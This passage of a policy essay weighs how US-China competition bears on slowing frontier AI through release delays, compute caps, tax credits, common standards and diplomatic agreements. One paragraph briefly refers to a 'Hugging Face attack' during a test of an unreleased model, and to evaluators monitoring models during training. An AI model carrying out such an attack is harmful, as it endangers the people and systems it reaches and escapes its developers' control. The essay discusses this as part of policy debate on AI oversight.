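A delay of up to about six months leaves the gap between released models unchanged and widens the gap between finished ones. After that, Chinese companies would reach the same level by their own efforts, and further delay would shrink the American lead in released models. In practice the gap would shrink sooner, because information leaks through spies and gossip before a release. The American companies would also lose sales, though probably not all of that money would go to Chinese competitors, according to the ChinaTalk article.

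A limit on computing power can shrink the lead more because it affects research itself. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of a six- or seven-month lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose all of it, although Chinese companies would have less to copy as they caught up. If the limit stayed fixed, the lead would shrink by about three more months each time China's computing power doubled.

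Even so, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could accept a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, while they go on selling and using AI as before. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and thinks this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months. If China put half of its computing power into research and all American research together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left over for everything else. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

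Parrack adds that pacing might not slow companies down at all, because hurried companies have accidents and then have to stop. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 fit this argument, but they lasted only 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. A cap that slowed research by 20 per cent would have to prevent much longer interruptions to make up for the lost time. He also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. That would matter a great deal, because he puts a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one.

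The measures that slow AI development least also do the least about what worries Amodei most. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test and involved a model that was never meant for public release, so neither a release delay nor a test before launch would have prevented it. Outside evaluators monitoring the model during training might have noticed the danger without slowing development much. If AI research speeds up so much that evaluators can't keep up, only a limit on the research itself would help, and the argument about losing the lead to China is strongest against that kind of limit.

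### How large a lead is enough?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". He didn't say how long a lead the country needs. On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far was far enough. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better.

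Without such a number, the demand to get ahead first can postpone regulation indefinitely, because people can argue that a three-month lead is too small to risk and a twelve-month lead too valuable to give up. Qian thinks anxiety sustains this demand, and that people add to the anxiety by citing Chinese advantages that have little to do with the best models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

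In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

A government could work out how long a lead it needs by deciding what the lead is for. If hospitals and power companies needed four months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a four-month lead would be enough for that purpose, and a country with a seven-month lead would have three months to spare. Other purposes would require longer or shorter leads, and a state that wants to dominate its rivals permanently might never have a long enough one.

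Amodei's figures are hard to reconcile. He thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But by his rule, a seven-month lead allows a slowdown of at most seven months, unless China slows down too. Cutting off all copying might raise the limit to about a year. A longer slowdown would require either Chinese cooperation or Chinese companies that slow down because American ones have.

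### What going without rules would cost

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) accepts the goal of national security but disputes that deregulation serves it. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". In his view, it rests on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that rules hold back innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. If every country acts on these assumptions, he expects each to remove its safeguards for fear of the others, leaving all of them more exposed to cyber attacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls.

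Abiri is most persuasive on the last assumption, which is missing from the numbered argument. A rule that stops criminals from getting help with a biological weapon protects Americans even if it slows AI development somewhat, so its effect on speed alone can't show whether the rule is worthwhile.

His evidence against a lasting lead is weaker. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and Qi cites a more recent figure of 2.7 per cent. These figures measure gaps in test scores, which can shrink even if the time by which China trails stays the same. If the best American model scores 80 and the best Chinese one 70, and a year later they score 98 and 96, China may still be seven months behind, because both models have few questions left to get right. Epoch's estimate in months is the better guide to how long a lead lasts.

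He also argues that good rules often help innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Clear rules can reassure investors. But a standard that creates demand for a new kind of car differs from a duty to test a product customers already want, so the comparison doesn't rule out that AI rules would slow innovation.

It may be possible to improve safety without slowing anyone down. In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. They think the usual regulatory tools are largely unavailable because people see them as holding back only American firms. So they propose using the tax system instead, with a credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure products, and a way to take the benefits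 back from unsafe developers.

A tax credit for safety work should appeal even to someone who believes every premise about China, since it makes that work cheaper and leaves companies free to go as fast as they like. But a company in a hurry could ignore the credit and skip the tests, and another might claim it for commercially useful safety work that it would have done anyway. The credit would do the most good if it covered only precautions that protect outsiders, and if a law required every company to take the most important of them.

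### A common minimum for companies

A rule that applies to all competitors addresses a company's complaint that it would fall behind if it alone were careful. Illinois SB 315, a measure on AI, can set one minimum standard for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so that none of them gains on the others by skipping what it requires. But the measure can't bind a laboratory in Beijing that does no business in Illinois.

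The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers who compete there have the same duties, so the rules don't burden American firms alone in that market. But the Act doesn't cover a model that a Chinese company offers only in China, and it exempts systems built solely for military purposes. It can therefore set minimum standards for much of a market race, but not for an arms race.

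The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either, because it is voluntary. It may help the American companies that signed it, since each can be a little more careful if it expects the others to do the same. But if one stops complying, the others have no way under the accord to compel it, and they can no longer expect the same care from everyone. The accord also includes no Chinese company.

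A common minimum standard for American companies thus solves the problem between them, but how much ground they would lose to China depends on the rule. A testing requirement would slow them so little that the loss hardly matters. A strict limit on computing power would set them back much more, which would make an understanding with China far more valuable.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

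The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue is about AI in general, which the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". China welcomed the plan, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before travelling to Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two governments would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

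Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's official news agency gave a vaguer version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the agency reported Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

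None of these steps slows anyone's AI development. The understanding about military decisions concerns an arms race and doesn't limit what companies build. The warning channel might keep an accident from turning into a confrontation. The shared testing methods are the most relevant to the argument about China because they could let both governments require the same tests. Neither government could then complain that only its own companies had to take them.

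An agreement on speed would be much harder to check. The New Indian Express article notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Tests of finished models are easier to verify. Most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so American testers can examine them without asking Beijing. Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models, which their makers do not publish.
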